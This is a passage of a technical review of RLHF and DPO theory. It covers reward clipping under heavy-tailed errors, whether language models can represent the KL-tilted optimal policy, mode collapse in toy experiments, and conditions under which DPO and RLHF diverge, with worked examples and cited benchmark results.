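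If the probability of a reward above t is 1/t², clipping rewards at 10 gives the top 1% of responses the same reward. Tilting then raises all their probabilities by the same factor, so responses with an original reward above a million remain one in ten billion of that group. Clipping therefore prevents a few extreme errors from dominating. It doesn't help if most of the top 1% score highly because of errors, and it removes any incentive to improve a response that has already reached the ceiling.

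Squashing has to apply to each reward separately. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that squashes the policy's average reward instead. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from π_ref is almost zero. The squashed average can therefore be near its maximum with almost no KL penalty, so every nearly optimal policy stays close to π_ref and is hardly more useful than π_ref.

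Some training algorithms limit the effect of outliers without changing the reward model. In its standard form, GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, no response can score above about 2.6 after this step, even if its original reward was a million. This keeps an outlier from causing an enormous update, but the update still pushes the policy towards the outlier.

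Bounding a reward can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where a few huge gains and losses account for much of the result. If its developers clip the rewards, the agent has no more reason to avoid bankruptcy than to avoid a bad day. A floor on a language model's rewards has the same effect, because a dangerous answer is then penalized no more than an unhelpful one.

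## Can a language model represent the optimal policy?

The short formula for the tilted policy gives probabilities for whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. To follow the tilted policy, the model needs the right probability for every next token, which depends on the rewards of all the responses that token could lead to. If no setting of the model's weights produces these probabilities, some loss remains no matter how many comparisons developers collect.

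### Every token depends on the ending

Suppose a response consists of two tokens, each 0 or 1. The base model picks both at random, so each of the four responses has probability 0.25. The response 11 earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and β = 0.5. Tilting multiplies the weight of 11 by exp(1/0.5), about 7.4, and leaves the other weights unchanged. After normalising, 11 has probability 0.71 and each of the others has just under 0.10. Both 10 and 11 begin with 1, so the first token should be 1 with probability 0.81.

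But the first token has no immediate reward, so a policy that reweighted each token only by its immediate reward would leave the probability of starting with 1 at 0.5. It would still choose the second token as π* does, writing 1 after 1 in 88% of cases, but it would produce 11 only 44% of the time. Its J_β is 0.36, compared with 0.48 for π* and 0.25 for the base model.

The quantity that carries the missing information is the soft value function. Let s be the prompt and the tokens so far. Its soft value is

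W(s) = β log E[ exp(r(x, y)/β) | s ],

where π_ref completes the response y from s. For a finished response, W is the reward. For the prompt alone, W is β log Z, the highest J_β that any policy can reach. Writing s+v for s followed by the token v, the optimal next-token probabilities are

π*(v|s) = π_ref(v|s) · exp( (W(s+v) − W(s)) / β ).

In the example, W is 0.48 at the start, 0.72 after a first token of 1, and 0 after a first token of 0. The rule multiplies the base probability that the first token is 1 by exp((0.72 − 0.48)/0.5), or about 1.6, which gives the 0.81 above.

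A soft value lies between the average reward under π_ref from s and the highest reward still possible. After a first token of 1, the average is 0.5 and the highest is 1. The soft value is 0.51 for β = 10, close to the average, and 0.93 for β = 0.1, close to the highest. With a weak penalty, the policy can strongly favour the high-reward ending at later tokens, so the soft value of a promising start is higher.

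Foster and colleagues compute soft values backwards from the end of the response:

W(s) = β log Σ π_ref(v|s) exp(W(s+v)/β), with the sum over next tokens v.

(If tokens also earn rewards along the way, the reward for v is added to W(s+v) in the exponent.) For two binary tokens, the recursion takes a few lines of arithmetic. For a response of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, it covers more than 10^450 endings, and a language model has to compute the same probabilities from the prefix alone, in one pass through the network.

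With binary rewards, the soft value depends only on p(s), the probability that the base model finishes correctly from s:

W(s) = β log( 1 + p(s) · (exp(1/β) − 1) ).

Suppose a first step in a maths problem raises the base model's chance of a right answer from 10% to 30%. The optimal policy then multiplies the probability of that step by 1.8 at β = 0.5, and by almost 3 when β is close to zero. Following π* therefore requires computing, at every token, how much each continuation would change the base model's chance of success.

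A network follows π* if its logit for v after s is log π_ref(v|s) + W(s+v)/β, up to a constant shared by all v. In *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this to train a network by treating its logits as value estimates and fitting them to the rewards of complete responses. Their method beat GRPO by an average of 1.3 percentage points across six mathematics benchmarks. Their proof that the method finds π* assumes realizability, so the proof doesn't show whether a real network can compute the values.

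### A linear reward can need a nonlinear policy

The token-level linear softmax class is the simplest example of the problem. Suppose the reward is a sum over positions of ⟨θ*_h, φ_h(s_h, y_h)⟩, which is linear in the features of each token. Then the sequence-level linear class contains π*, but Foster and colleagues prove that the token-level class built from the same features may not.

The two-token example shows why. The first token earns no reward, so its feature vector can be the same for 0 and 1. The second token can have a feature that is 1 if it completes 11 and 0 otherwise. The reward is linear in these features. But a token-level policy multiplies the weights of both possible first tokens by the same factor, whatever its parameters, so it starts with 1 exactly half the time. The best policy in the class is the shortsighted one described above, and its J_β stays 0.12 below the optimum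 even with unlimited data.

Foster and colleagues use the same construction with a larger reward. For β = 1 and any small δ, they give one response a reward log(3/δ) higher than that of the other three. The optimal policy generates this response with probability at least 1 − δ, but no token-level policy built on those features generates it with probability above one half. For δ = 0.01, the reward difference is about 5.7, and the two probabilities are at least 99% and at most 50%.

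The token-level class contains π* exactly when the differences in soft value between possible next tokens are linear in the features. If there are intermediate rewards, these differences must also include each token's own reward. The features must therefore describe the reward likely to follow a token as well as the token's own contribution. In the example, a single feature that distinguishes 0 from 1 in the first position is enough. If developers train only a language model's last layer, the last hidden layer would have to encode how well a response is likely to end. Pre-training may provide some of this information, since knowing where a proof is heading makes its next line easier to predict. However, no theorem guarantees that the encoding is linear or that it matches the reward in question.

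When developers train all the layers, the network can learn new features, so this negative result no longer applies. The optimal policy can always be written as a softmax at each token, with the soft values as logits. The remaining question is whether a network of reasonable size can compute those soft values.

### Easy to check, hard to write

For some rewards, no efficient network can represent the optimal policy. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) shows that some sets of strings have a fast membership test but are not the support of any efficient autoregressive model, where the support is the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above zero. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) adapts the argument to a base model conditioned on its output passing a checker. For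 binary rewards, this conditioned model is the limit of the tilted policy as β goes to zero.

The theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but no quick general method for finding them. "Quick" means taking time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Under that assumption, for some quick base model and quick checker, no quick autoregressive model has the same support as the conditioned model.

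The proof uses strings that contain a logical formula, the symbol #, and a proposed value of 0 or 1 for each variable. For example, given the formula "(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃)", the values 110 make both parts true, while 010 makes the first part false. The base model can generate every string of this form, and the checker accepts a string if the values make the formula true. The conditioned model therefore generates a formula only if some choice of values makes it true.

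If a fast autoregressive model had the same support, we could check whether a formula has a solution by feeding the formula to the model token by token and multiplying the probabilities. A product above zero would mean that a solution exists. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can do this check, so no such model exists.

A model with an ordinary softmax and finite logits gives every string nonzero probability, including those the checker rejects, so the conclusion is trivial for such models. The proof is informative because it also covers models that can give tokens zero probability.

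Lin and colleagues start from a stronger conjecture (NP ⊄ P/poly) and rule out more models. Their result holds even if a model has different parameters for each string length and developers use unlimited data and computation to find them, as long as the number of parameters grows only polynomially with length. They also compare autoregressive models with alternatives that each lack one convenient property.

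| Type of model | Compact parameters? | Quick to score a given string? | Quick to sample from? | Which sets of strings can be its support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some, but not all, sets with a quick membership test |
| Energy-based (scores whole strings without normalising) | Yes | Yes | No | Every set with a quick membership test |
| Autoregressive with hidden tokens | Yes | No | Yes | Every set in NP |
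| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes | Any set |

The tilted policy is an energy-based model. We can easily compute π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) for a given response, but this doesn't give us a way to sample responses in proportion to it.

Hidden tokens help with the formula example because the model can use them to choose the values first, then write a formula that those values satisfy. Models that reason in hidden text before answering produce such tokens. But this doesn't help when a user supplies the formula, because the model then has to find values that satisfy it.

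### What the worst case leaves open

These theorems concern supports, and for β > 0 the tilted policy gives positive probability to every output that π_ref does. The support argument therefore doesn't apply directly to RLHF with a KL penalty. Computing the tilted policy exactly is still hard in the formula example. If the base model samples the values uniformly, the probability of any one assignment under π* determines Z, and Z determines how many solutions the formula has.

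Approximating π* can be much easier. Suppose a formula has 100 variables and one solution, which the base model produces with probability of about 10^(−30). At β = 0.1, tilting multiplies that probability by only about 22,000. The base model is then nearly optimal under J_β, even though it almost never solves the problem. β would have to fall to about 0.014 for the tilted policy to write the solution half the time. At that β, a fast model that came close to π* on every formula could find solutions by sampling, which few computer scientists believe is possible.

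So approximation becomes hard here only when the penalty is very weak and the base model almost never succeeds. If the base model succeeds once in 100 tries, a developer can sample exactly from the conditioned model by drawing responses until one passes the check, which takes 100 draws on average. This is quick, but a network might still be unable to produce the same distribution in a single pass.

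The theorems also show only that some combination of base model and checker is hard. They don't show that rewards for helpfulness or correct code are among the hard cases. Many of these rewards are probably easier than logical formulas, because a half-written answer is often good evidence of how it will turn out. But this is a guess, and I know of no proof for a realistic reward and a transformer.

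Kim and colleagues discuss simpler constraints, such as never using the word "malaria". Blocking that token guarantees compliance but gives the wrong distribution. The blocked model would write "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" as often as before, and then finish the sentence another way. The conditioned model would write this opening less often, because it so often leads to the forbidden word. Kim and colleagues know of no exact autoregressive solution for neural language models here, though they don't prove that none exists. Dynamic programming solves the problem exactly if the base model conditions on only a fixed number of previous tokens. A constraint on how the response begins is also easy, since the model can start from the required text and continue as usual.

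Kim and colleagues also measured how closely an approximation can match the target. They used Gemma-2B, a small open model that includes the string "amazing" in 0.23% of its 30-token texts, and the target was this model conditioned on including the string. One crude method forces the word in as the last token if it hasn't appeared by then. The KL divergence of the target from this method is 6.06. When they instead trained the model towards the target and discarded outputs that lacked the word, the divergence fell to 0.63. The trained model had learned much of the look-ahead, but it still needed the filter to guarantee the word.

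### Training when the target is out of reach

If the network can't represent π*, training will produce some other policy. Dymetman examines which one in an example small enough to compute exactly. Each response is three tokens long, and each token is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. A checker gives a reward of 1 if the first and last tokens match, which is true of nine sequences. The base model satisfies the checker about 35% of the time.

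The policy class contains only bigram models, in which each token depends only on the one immediately before it. The last token can't depend directly on the first, so a bigram model can't represent the conditioned base model or the base model itself, whose last token depends on both earlier ones. Dymetman maximised J_β by gradient ascent with exact gradients for a range of penalty weights.

| β | Entropy of the trained policy | Most likely sequences |
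|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest widely spread |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. It is about 3.1 under a strong penalty and about 2.0 for the conditioned base model. As β falls, the share of valid sequences rises to nearly 1, but the entropy drops to 0.04. The policy then puts almost all its probability on one sequence, which is known as mode collapse. Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random base models and found the same pattern.

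The class contains policies much closer to the target than the collapsed policy is. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses. By this measure, the collapsed policy is 0.67 from the conditioned base model, while the closest bigram policy that Dymetman found is 0.37 from it. However, the bigram policy that is closest by another measure, discussed below, satisfies the checker only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model, so a user who wants one valid answer would be better off with the collapsed policy.

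A bigram policy that always writes valid sequences cannot avoid some of the collapse. Its last token depends only on the middle one but must match the first, so each middle token can appear with only one first token and one last token. With three possible middle tokens, it can write at most three of the nine valid sequences.

The limits of bigram policies do not explain the final step, from three sequences to one. A bigram policy can copy its first token twice and so write 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions. These sequences are all valid, and the policy's KL divergence from the base model is about 1.7, compared with about 2.2 for always writing 000. The three-sequence policy therefore scores higher on J_β at every β, so gradient ascent evidently failed to find the best policy in the class. At β = 0.01, the two scores differ by only about 0.004, so spreading out again would improve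 the score very little.

Dymetman's control experiment suggests that the optimiser also contributes to the collapse. The experiment used a policy class in which the last token can depend on both earlier ones, so it could represent the conditioned base model. Training from the base model still collapsed when β was small. Dymetman attributes this to the strong early push towards validity, which drives the policy to a near-deterministic solution before it can approach the target. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Gradually lowering β may therefore prevent some of the collapse, even without a larger network.

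The general argument for mode collapse extends Dymetman's earlier example with five answers, in which a small β favoured the policy that was right more often over the one closer to the target. A network can easily memorise one valid response by giving each of its tokens a high probability, but matching the conditioned base model requires correct probabilities at every point where valid responses diverge. If the policies that produce valid responses most often, among those the network can represent, are also the most concentrated, a small β will favour them. Dymetman calls this a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee, because nobody has proved that the condition holds for real networks.

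Dymetman offers the argument as an explanation for a pattern in models trained on problems with checkable answers. Several groups have found that such training improves accuracy on a single attempt but reduces the chance that at least one of many attempts is right, sometimes below the base model's level. The toy experiment makes the explanation plausible. But collapse also occurred when the class contained the target, so a loss of diversity in a large model isn't good evidence that the model can't represent π*.

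### Training towards the conditioned model directly

The KL penalty measures the divergence of the policy from a target. This divergence is large when the policy writes responses that the target excludes, but can stay small when the policy omits responses that the target includes. Dymetman proposes reversing the order to KL(p* ‖ π), where p* is the conditioned base model. This averages log(p*(y)/π(y)) over valid responses, so it becomes large if the policy gives very little probability to any common one. It is finite for every softmax policy. Kim and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning on base-model samples that passed the checker minimises this divergence, although it discards most of the samples when valid ones are rare.

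The α-divergences lie between the two orders of the KL divergence. Dymetman cites experiments by Kruszewski and colleagues (2026) in which divergences closer to KL(p* ‖ π) gave more diverse answers but lower precision. Dymetman also cites Li and colleagues (2025), who reported that changing the divergence improved both single-attempt and many-attempt accuracy.

In the bigram example, the policy that minimises the reversed divergence has a divergence of 1.02, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed policy. But it satisfies the checker only 39% of the time, when chance would give 33%, because it reproduces which tokens tend to follow each other but misses the link between the first token and the last.

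A filter that discards invalid outputs can supply that link. Kim and colleagues prove that if a policy passes the checker with probability q, filtering reduces KL(p* ‖ π) by exactly log(1/q). For q = 0.39, the reduction is 0.94, which leaves a divergence of about 0.08, and each valid response takes an average of 2.6 draws. Filtering barely reduces the collapsed policy's divergence, because nearly all of its outputs are already valid.

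## Are RLHF and DPO still equivalent outside the tabular case?

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 to optimise the RLHF objective without a separate reward model or policy gradient. But their derivation starts from the formula for the tilted policy, and a network may be unable to represent that policy.

### Where the derivation needs every distribution

The tilted policy under the true reward is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r*(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

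r*(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) for text, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Under Bradley-Terry, annotators therefore prefer y to y′ with probability

σ( β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − β log( π*(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x) ) ).

The reward has dropped out, and the only unknown left is π*. DPO replaces π* with a trainable policy π_θ and chooses the θ that maximises the sum, over all comparisons, of

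log σ( r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻) ), with r_θ(x, y) = β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Theorists call r_θ the policy's implicit reward. DPO is ordinary reward fitting, except that the reward must be β times the log-ratio of some policy in the class to the reference policy.

The equivalence can fail when π_θ replaces π* in the derivation. If the policy class contains π*, DPO finds it with enough comparisons. A tabular class always contains π* because it includes every distribution, but a smaller class can contain it too. If the class doesn't contain π*, no implicit reward matches r*, and the two methods optimize different objectives. RLHF with an accurate reward model maximizes J_β over the policies in the class, while DPO fits the implicit reward that best predicts the annotators' choices.

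*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives another condition. It states that the two objectives are equivalent if and only if, for every comparison in the data,

log( π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) > −( r*(x, y⁺) − r*(x, y⁻) ) / β.

This inequality holds exactly when π* gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This is useful to know because a strong penalty can leave a better response less likely than a worse one. But the two methods can share an optimum even when the inequality fails. Suppose π_ref gives the worse of two responses 99% of the time, the better one's reward is higher by 1, and β = 1. The inequality fails, but with unlimited comparisons DPO multiplies the odds of the better response by e, just as tilting does.

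### A projection that depends on the data

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO finds when the class is too small. They assume unlimited comparisons that follow Bradley-Terry exactly, so neither noise nor scarce data can cause a failure. They prove that DPO then minimises

Σ n(x, y, y′) · KL( p*(y ≻ y′) ‖ p_θ(y ≻ y′) ),

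where the sum is over all pairs of responses, p* and p_θ are the choice probabilities under r* and r_θ, and n is the share of comparisons spent on each pair. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards. If r* is in that set, the minimum is zero and the shares don't matter. Otherwise the fit has to be wrong somewhere, and it will be wrong mainly on the pairs that annotators seldom compared.

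The example has one prompt and three responses, called fair, good and bad, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Up to a constant shared by all responses, the implicit rewards are βθ for fair, −βθ for good and 0 for bad. No θ makes these match the true rewards, because any θ that puts fair above bad also puts good below bad.

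Suppose nearly all comparisons are between fair and bad. The true reward difference is 1 and the implicit reward difference is βθ, so DPO sets θ close to 1/β, which is 0.3 when β = 10/3. The policy then produces the fair response 44% of the time and the good one 24% of the time, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.92.

RLHF does better if its reward model has no such restriction. It can then learn all three rewards from unlimited data, as long as some comparisons involve the good response. Raising θ from zero mostly moves probability from good to fair, so RLHF lowers θ. At θ = −0.3 the average reward is 1.11. With β = 10/3, the KL penalty makes RLHF stop earlier, at about θ = −0.18. In general, if RLHF has an accurate reward and finds the best policy in its class, that policy's true reward is at least as high as π_ref's, because π_ref is also in the class and has no KL penalty.

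The table shows what each mix of comparisons gives for β = 10/3.

| Method and data | θ | Average true reward | J_β |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all fair against bad | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| DPO, nearly all good against bad | −0.60 | 1.24 | 0.88 |
| DPO, nearly all fair against good | −0.15 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally often | −0.13 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
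| RLHF with the true reward | −0.18 | 1.06 | 1.03 |

When most comparisons are between good and bad, DPO shifts the policy in the right direction but too far. The resulting policy earns more reward than RLHF's, but its KL penalty is so large that its J_β is below that of the untrained policy.

If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves the wrong way in this example only when comparisons of fair with bad make up more than about 65% of the data. Pairs drawn from the uniform starting policy would be evenly split, and DPO would then come close to the RLHF solution. The example is therefore a reason for caution with datasets whose responses come from another source, as they often do, but it isn't evidence that DPO usually makes models worse. It does refute the idea that good coverage is enough for DPO. Coverage is good here because no policy can make any response more than 3 times as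 likely as it is under the uniform starting policy.

### Large β and the AuxDPO repair

In the three-response example the implicit reward is linear in θ, apart from the shared constant, so the calculations hold for every β. For a neural network, the implicit rewards form a curved surface. Gopalan and colleagues replace this surface with its tangent at the starting parameters θ₀:

r_θ(x, y) ≈ β ⟨∇log π_ref(y|x), θ − θ₀⟩.

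They justify this by assuming that β is large. The implicit reward has to match true rewards of a fixed size, so a larger β means a smaller change in the log-ratio. The parameters then move a distance of order 1/β, and the approximation error is of the same order.

In the same limit, the RLHF optimum is approximately

θ₀ + (1/β) · F⁻¹ · E[ r*(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) ],

with y drawn from π_ref and F the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π_ref times its own transpose. This is a natural policy gradient step, which measures distance by how much the policy changes instead of how much the parameters do. In the example the formula gives θ = −1/(2β), or −0.15 for β = 10/3, where the exact answer is about −0.18. For β = 10 the two are −0.050 and −0.053.

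The formula also shows which parts of the reward don't affect RLHF. Adding any function δ(x, y) to r* leaves the step unchanged if the average of δ(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) is zero. In the example, the gradient is 1 for fair, −1 for good and 0 for bad, so this holds for any δ that is equal for fair and good. The policy's one parameter only shifts probability between fair and good, so a bonus that both receive has no effect.

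AuxDPO, the method that Gopalan and colleagues propose, gives every response an extra reward δ that satisfies this condition and fits r_θ + δ to the comparisons. The true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 are the sum of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can represent, and 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which δ can supply. The fit is now exact, so AuxDPO sets θ = −0.15 whatever the mix of comparisons, even when nearly all of them are between fair and bad.

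With real data, each comparison gets two extra variables, one per response, and a penalty keeps them near the allowed set. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with questions from many academic subjects. They also trained it on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro questions. DPOP is another variant of DPO.

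| Method | Accuracy after training on UltraFeedback | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO's lead over DPO was especially large when training was limited to the last transformer block or a small adapter, as one would expect if a restricted policy class causes the problem. But with Llama 3.2 1B, IPO gained slightly more than AuxDPO in one test of transfer to MMLU-Pro.

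These results are encouraging, but it isn't clear that the theory explains them, because it requires a large β and doesn't cover transfer to new subjects, where the gains were largest. A large model also has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the gradients for different responses are probably linearly independent. If they are, only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint exactly on the dataset, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. Any benefit in a large model then depends on the penalty being soft, and the extra variables may help partly because the model doesn't have to fit every comparison.

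### Which method needs more data?

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods with limited data. They assume a reward that is linear in d_R features, a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features up to normalisation, and perfect optimisation. They measure how far the trained policy's average true reward falls below the highest possible, with no penalty subtracted. When both classes contain their targets, the gaps are of order

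√(d_R / n) for RLHF and d_P / (β n) for DPO,

plus a term for each that is proportional to β and reflects the cost of staying near π_ref. The bounds also contain factors for how well the data cover the features.

A small β reduces the error from staying near π_ref but increases DPO's statistical error, so Nika and colleagues balance the two by setting β on the order of √(d_P/n). DPO's total error is then of the same order, and which method has the smaller error depends on whether the reward or the policy has fewer features. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 comparisons, 100 reward features and 400 policy features, RLHF's error is 0.1 and DPO's is 0.2.

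For a fixed β, DPO probably has no real advantage over RLHF in how fast its error shrinks, even though its error bound falls as 1/n and RLHF's as 1/√n. Under the KL penalty, small reward errors add only about their square divided by β to RLHF's error, so with good coverage RLHF also achieves a rate of order d_R/(βn).

If the true reward isn't linear, RLHF has an additional error as large as the mismatch, and more data can't remove it. DPO's additional error is β · KL(π_best ‖ π*), where π_best is the best penalised policy in the class. Nika and colleagues argue that a developer can control this error by lowering β. But π* also changes with β, and the divergence can grow as fast as 1/β, so lowering β may not reduce the error. For example, suppose that in the earlier three-response policy class, the response with the fixed weight has a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0. No θ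 makes the policy write the rewarded response more than a third of the time. DPO's additional error is 0.56 at β = 0.1 and rises towards 2/3 as β goes to zero.

### Which class is wrong?

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, separate errors in the reward class from errors in the policy class. They score RLHF and DPO by J_β under the true reward and assume unlimited comparisons between responses drawn from π_ref. They also consider online DPO, in which annotators or a reward model compare new pairs of responses drawn from the current policy during training.

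| Reward class contains r*? | Policy class contains π*? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach π* |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse, even online |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches π*; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No, and both classes express the same rewards | RLHF and DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one class expresses more rewards than the other | Either can win |

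The tie follows from the derivation of DPO. If the reward model can represent only the implicit rewards of policies in the class, RLHF and DPO fit the same function to the same data. The tilted policy for that function is the policy it came from, so RLHF's second step returns the policy DPO found. In the three-response example, RLHF would therefore also reach θ = 0.3 if its reward model were limited to multiples of (1, −1, 0). RLHF's advantage there came entirely from its more flexible reward model.

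Online DPO can beat both because it changes the weights in the projection. Drawing comparisons from the current policy makes the fit most accurate on the responses the policy generates.

It is hard to say which row describes a real model. Developers sometimes use a reward model much smaller than the policy; OpenAI's InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. But a small network may represent the reward well while a large one fails to represent π*, which requires soft values at every token. For this reason, Shi and colleagues consider an inadequate policy class more common than an inadequate reward class. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also finds an advantage for RLHF. Under a misspecification of size γ, it derives a loss of at least order γ for DPO and at most order γ² for RLHF. However, it assumes that the reward class contains a function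 within order γ² of the true reward, which by itself implies most of RLHF's advantage.

Shi and colleagues also find a difference when both classes are adequate. In their example, the model writes two tokens, and the reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features. Fitting a reward model therefore requires finding only those k weights. The policy for the first token also depends on the second token's reward, through a soft value that can depend on all d features. With n comparisons, a reward model fitted with a penalty on the size of its weights has error of order √(k log d / n), while the error of DPO's implicit reward is at least of order d/n.

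With d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 10,000, these are about 0.1 and 1, ignoring constants. But d/n shrinks faster as n grows. Beyond about 1.1 million comparisons it is the smaller of the two, and the result no longer shows a gap between the methods. A second estimator, which searches over all small sets of features, keeps its advantage at every n because its error is of order k log d / n, but it is too slow to use with many features.

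In experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, Shi and colleagues trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. The reward model learned more, and its advantage was larger with fewer comparisons.

### An analysis without the substitution

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, don't use the substitution of π_θ for π*. They treat DPO, IPO and several related methods as the minimisation of a loss over a policy class, and ask when a low loss implies a good policy. With the logistic loss and Bradley-Terry choices, their benchmark for DPO is again π*. If the trained policy's expected loss is within ε of the benchmark's, they prove that

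KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R / 2) · Cε/c.

C measures how well the data cover the responses that π* generates, c is the curvature of the loss, and R bounds the difference between the log-ratios of two responses. Curvature matters because two very different policies can have almost the same loss when the loss is nearly flat.

The theorem still assumes that the class contains the benchmark, so it doesn't cover the misspecified case. But it does show another way DPO can fail. DPO's logistic loss flattens as DPO pushes the winner further ahead of the loser, whereas IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere.

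Agarwal and colleagues tested this by training a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise articles. With DPO, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, whereas with IPO it peaked about as quickly and stayed there. By the end, DPO had an R of about 73 and a curvature of 0.00066, compared with 4.7 and 2.0 for IPO. At R = 73, e^R is above 10^31, which makes the guarantee for DPO useless.

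During the collapse, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell sharply. The loss depends only on the difference between their log-ratios, so it keeps decreasing if the rejected response's probability falls faster. The lost probability goes to responses outside the data, and the comparisons provide no information about those responses.

### Why does reinforcement learning still help?

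Developers often train the reward model and the policy from the same starting network on the same comparisons. Given the tie in Shi and colleagues' table, RLHF should then have little advantage. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, had proved this equivalence for matching classes, though their proof for the version with a reference policy also assumes realizability. They also point out that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and that sampling from the policy adds none.

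Yet RLHF did better when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss throughout so that the choice of algorithm couldn't explain the difference. For online DPO, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and training used the best and worst as a pair. The reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as offline DPO. GPT-4o judged the trained models' summaries against human-written ones.

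| Training of the 1.4-billion-parameter model | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% |

Swamy and colleagues tested six explanations and found the least evidence against one based on the gap between generating and verifying. Judging a summary may take a simpler function than writing one, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. The first step of RLHF would then learn a simple reward, and the second would find a policy that is optimal for it. Even if the reward and policy classes are equally large, the two steps together would search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches the whole policy class.

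In support of this, Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters was about as good as one of 6.9 billion at picking the best of several summaries. They also predicted that online training would lose its advantage where generating is no harder than verifying. For two-word summaries, online DPO won 23.2% of comparisons and offline DPO won 21.9%. In another test, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a hidden reference summary. A simple function can't compute this score because it would have to know the hidden text. Online DPO scored 0.352 on this test and offline DPO scored 0.354.

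Both predictions came true, but the ROUGE-L test is weak evidence for this explanation. A reward model without access to the reference summary will rank summaries poorly, so online training would help little under almost any explanation.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue against a related explanation, that an implicit reward model does badly because it has to learn to generate right answers as well as recognise them. An implicit reward depends on the ratio of two probabilities, which can be high even when both are tiny. Razin et al. prove that an implicit reward can put every right answer above every wrong one by a margin of δ even if the total probability of right answers rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = β, a model that starts out solving a problem once in a billion tries could, after training, rank every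 right answer above every wrong one and still solve the problem fewer than three times in a billion.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training on comparisons, the implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, yet the language model behind the implicit reward produced no correct routes. So an implicit reward model isn't necessarily at a disadvantage when solutions are much harder to generate than to verify. This weakens the argument from difficulty alone, but it doesn't settle the matter for summaries, because ranking selected pairs requires much less than matching π* on every response.

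Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how the implicit reward depends on individual words. An ordinary reward model computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. If "Yes, I agree" and "That's right" have similar representations, raising the score of one also raises the other's. An implicit reward is computed from token probabilities. Making "Yes" more likely as the first word makes "That's" less likely, so training can lower the reward of a paraphrase of the preferred answer.

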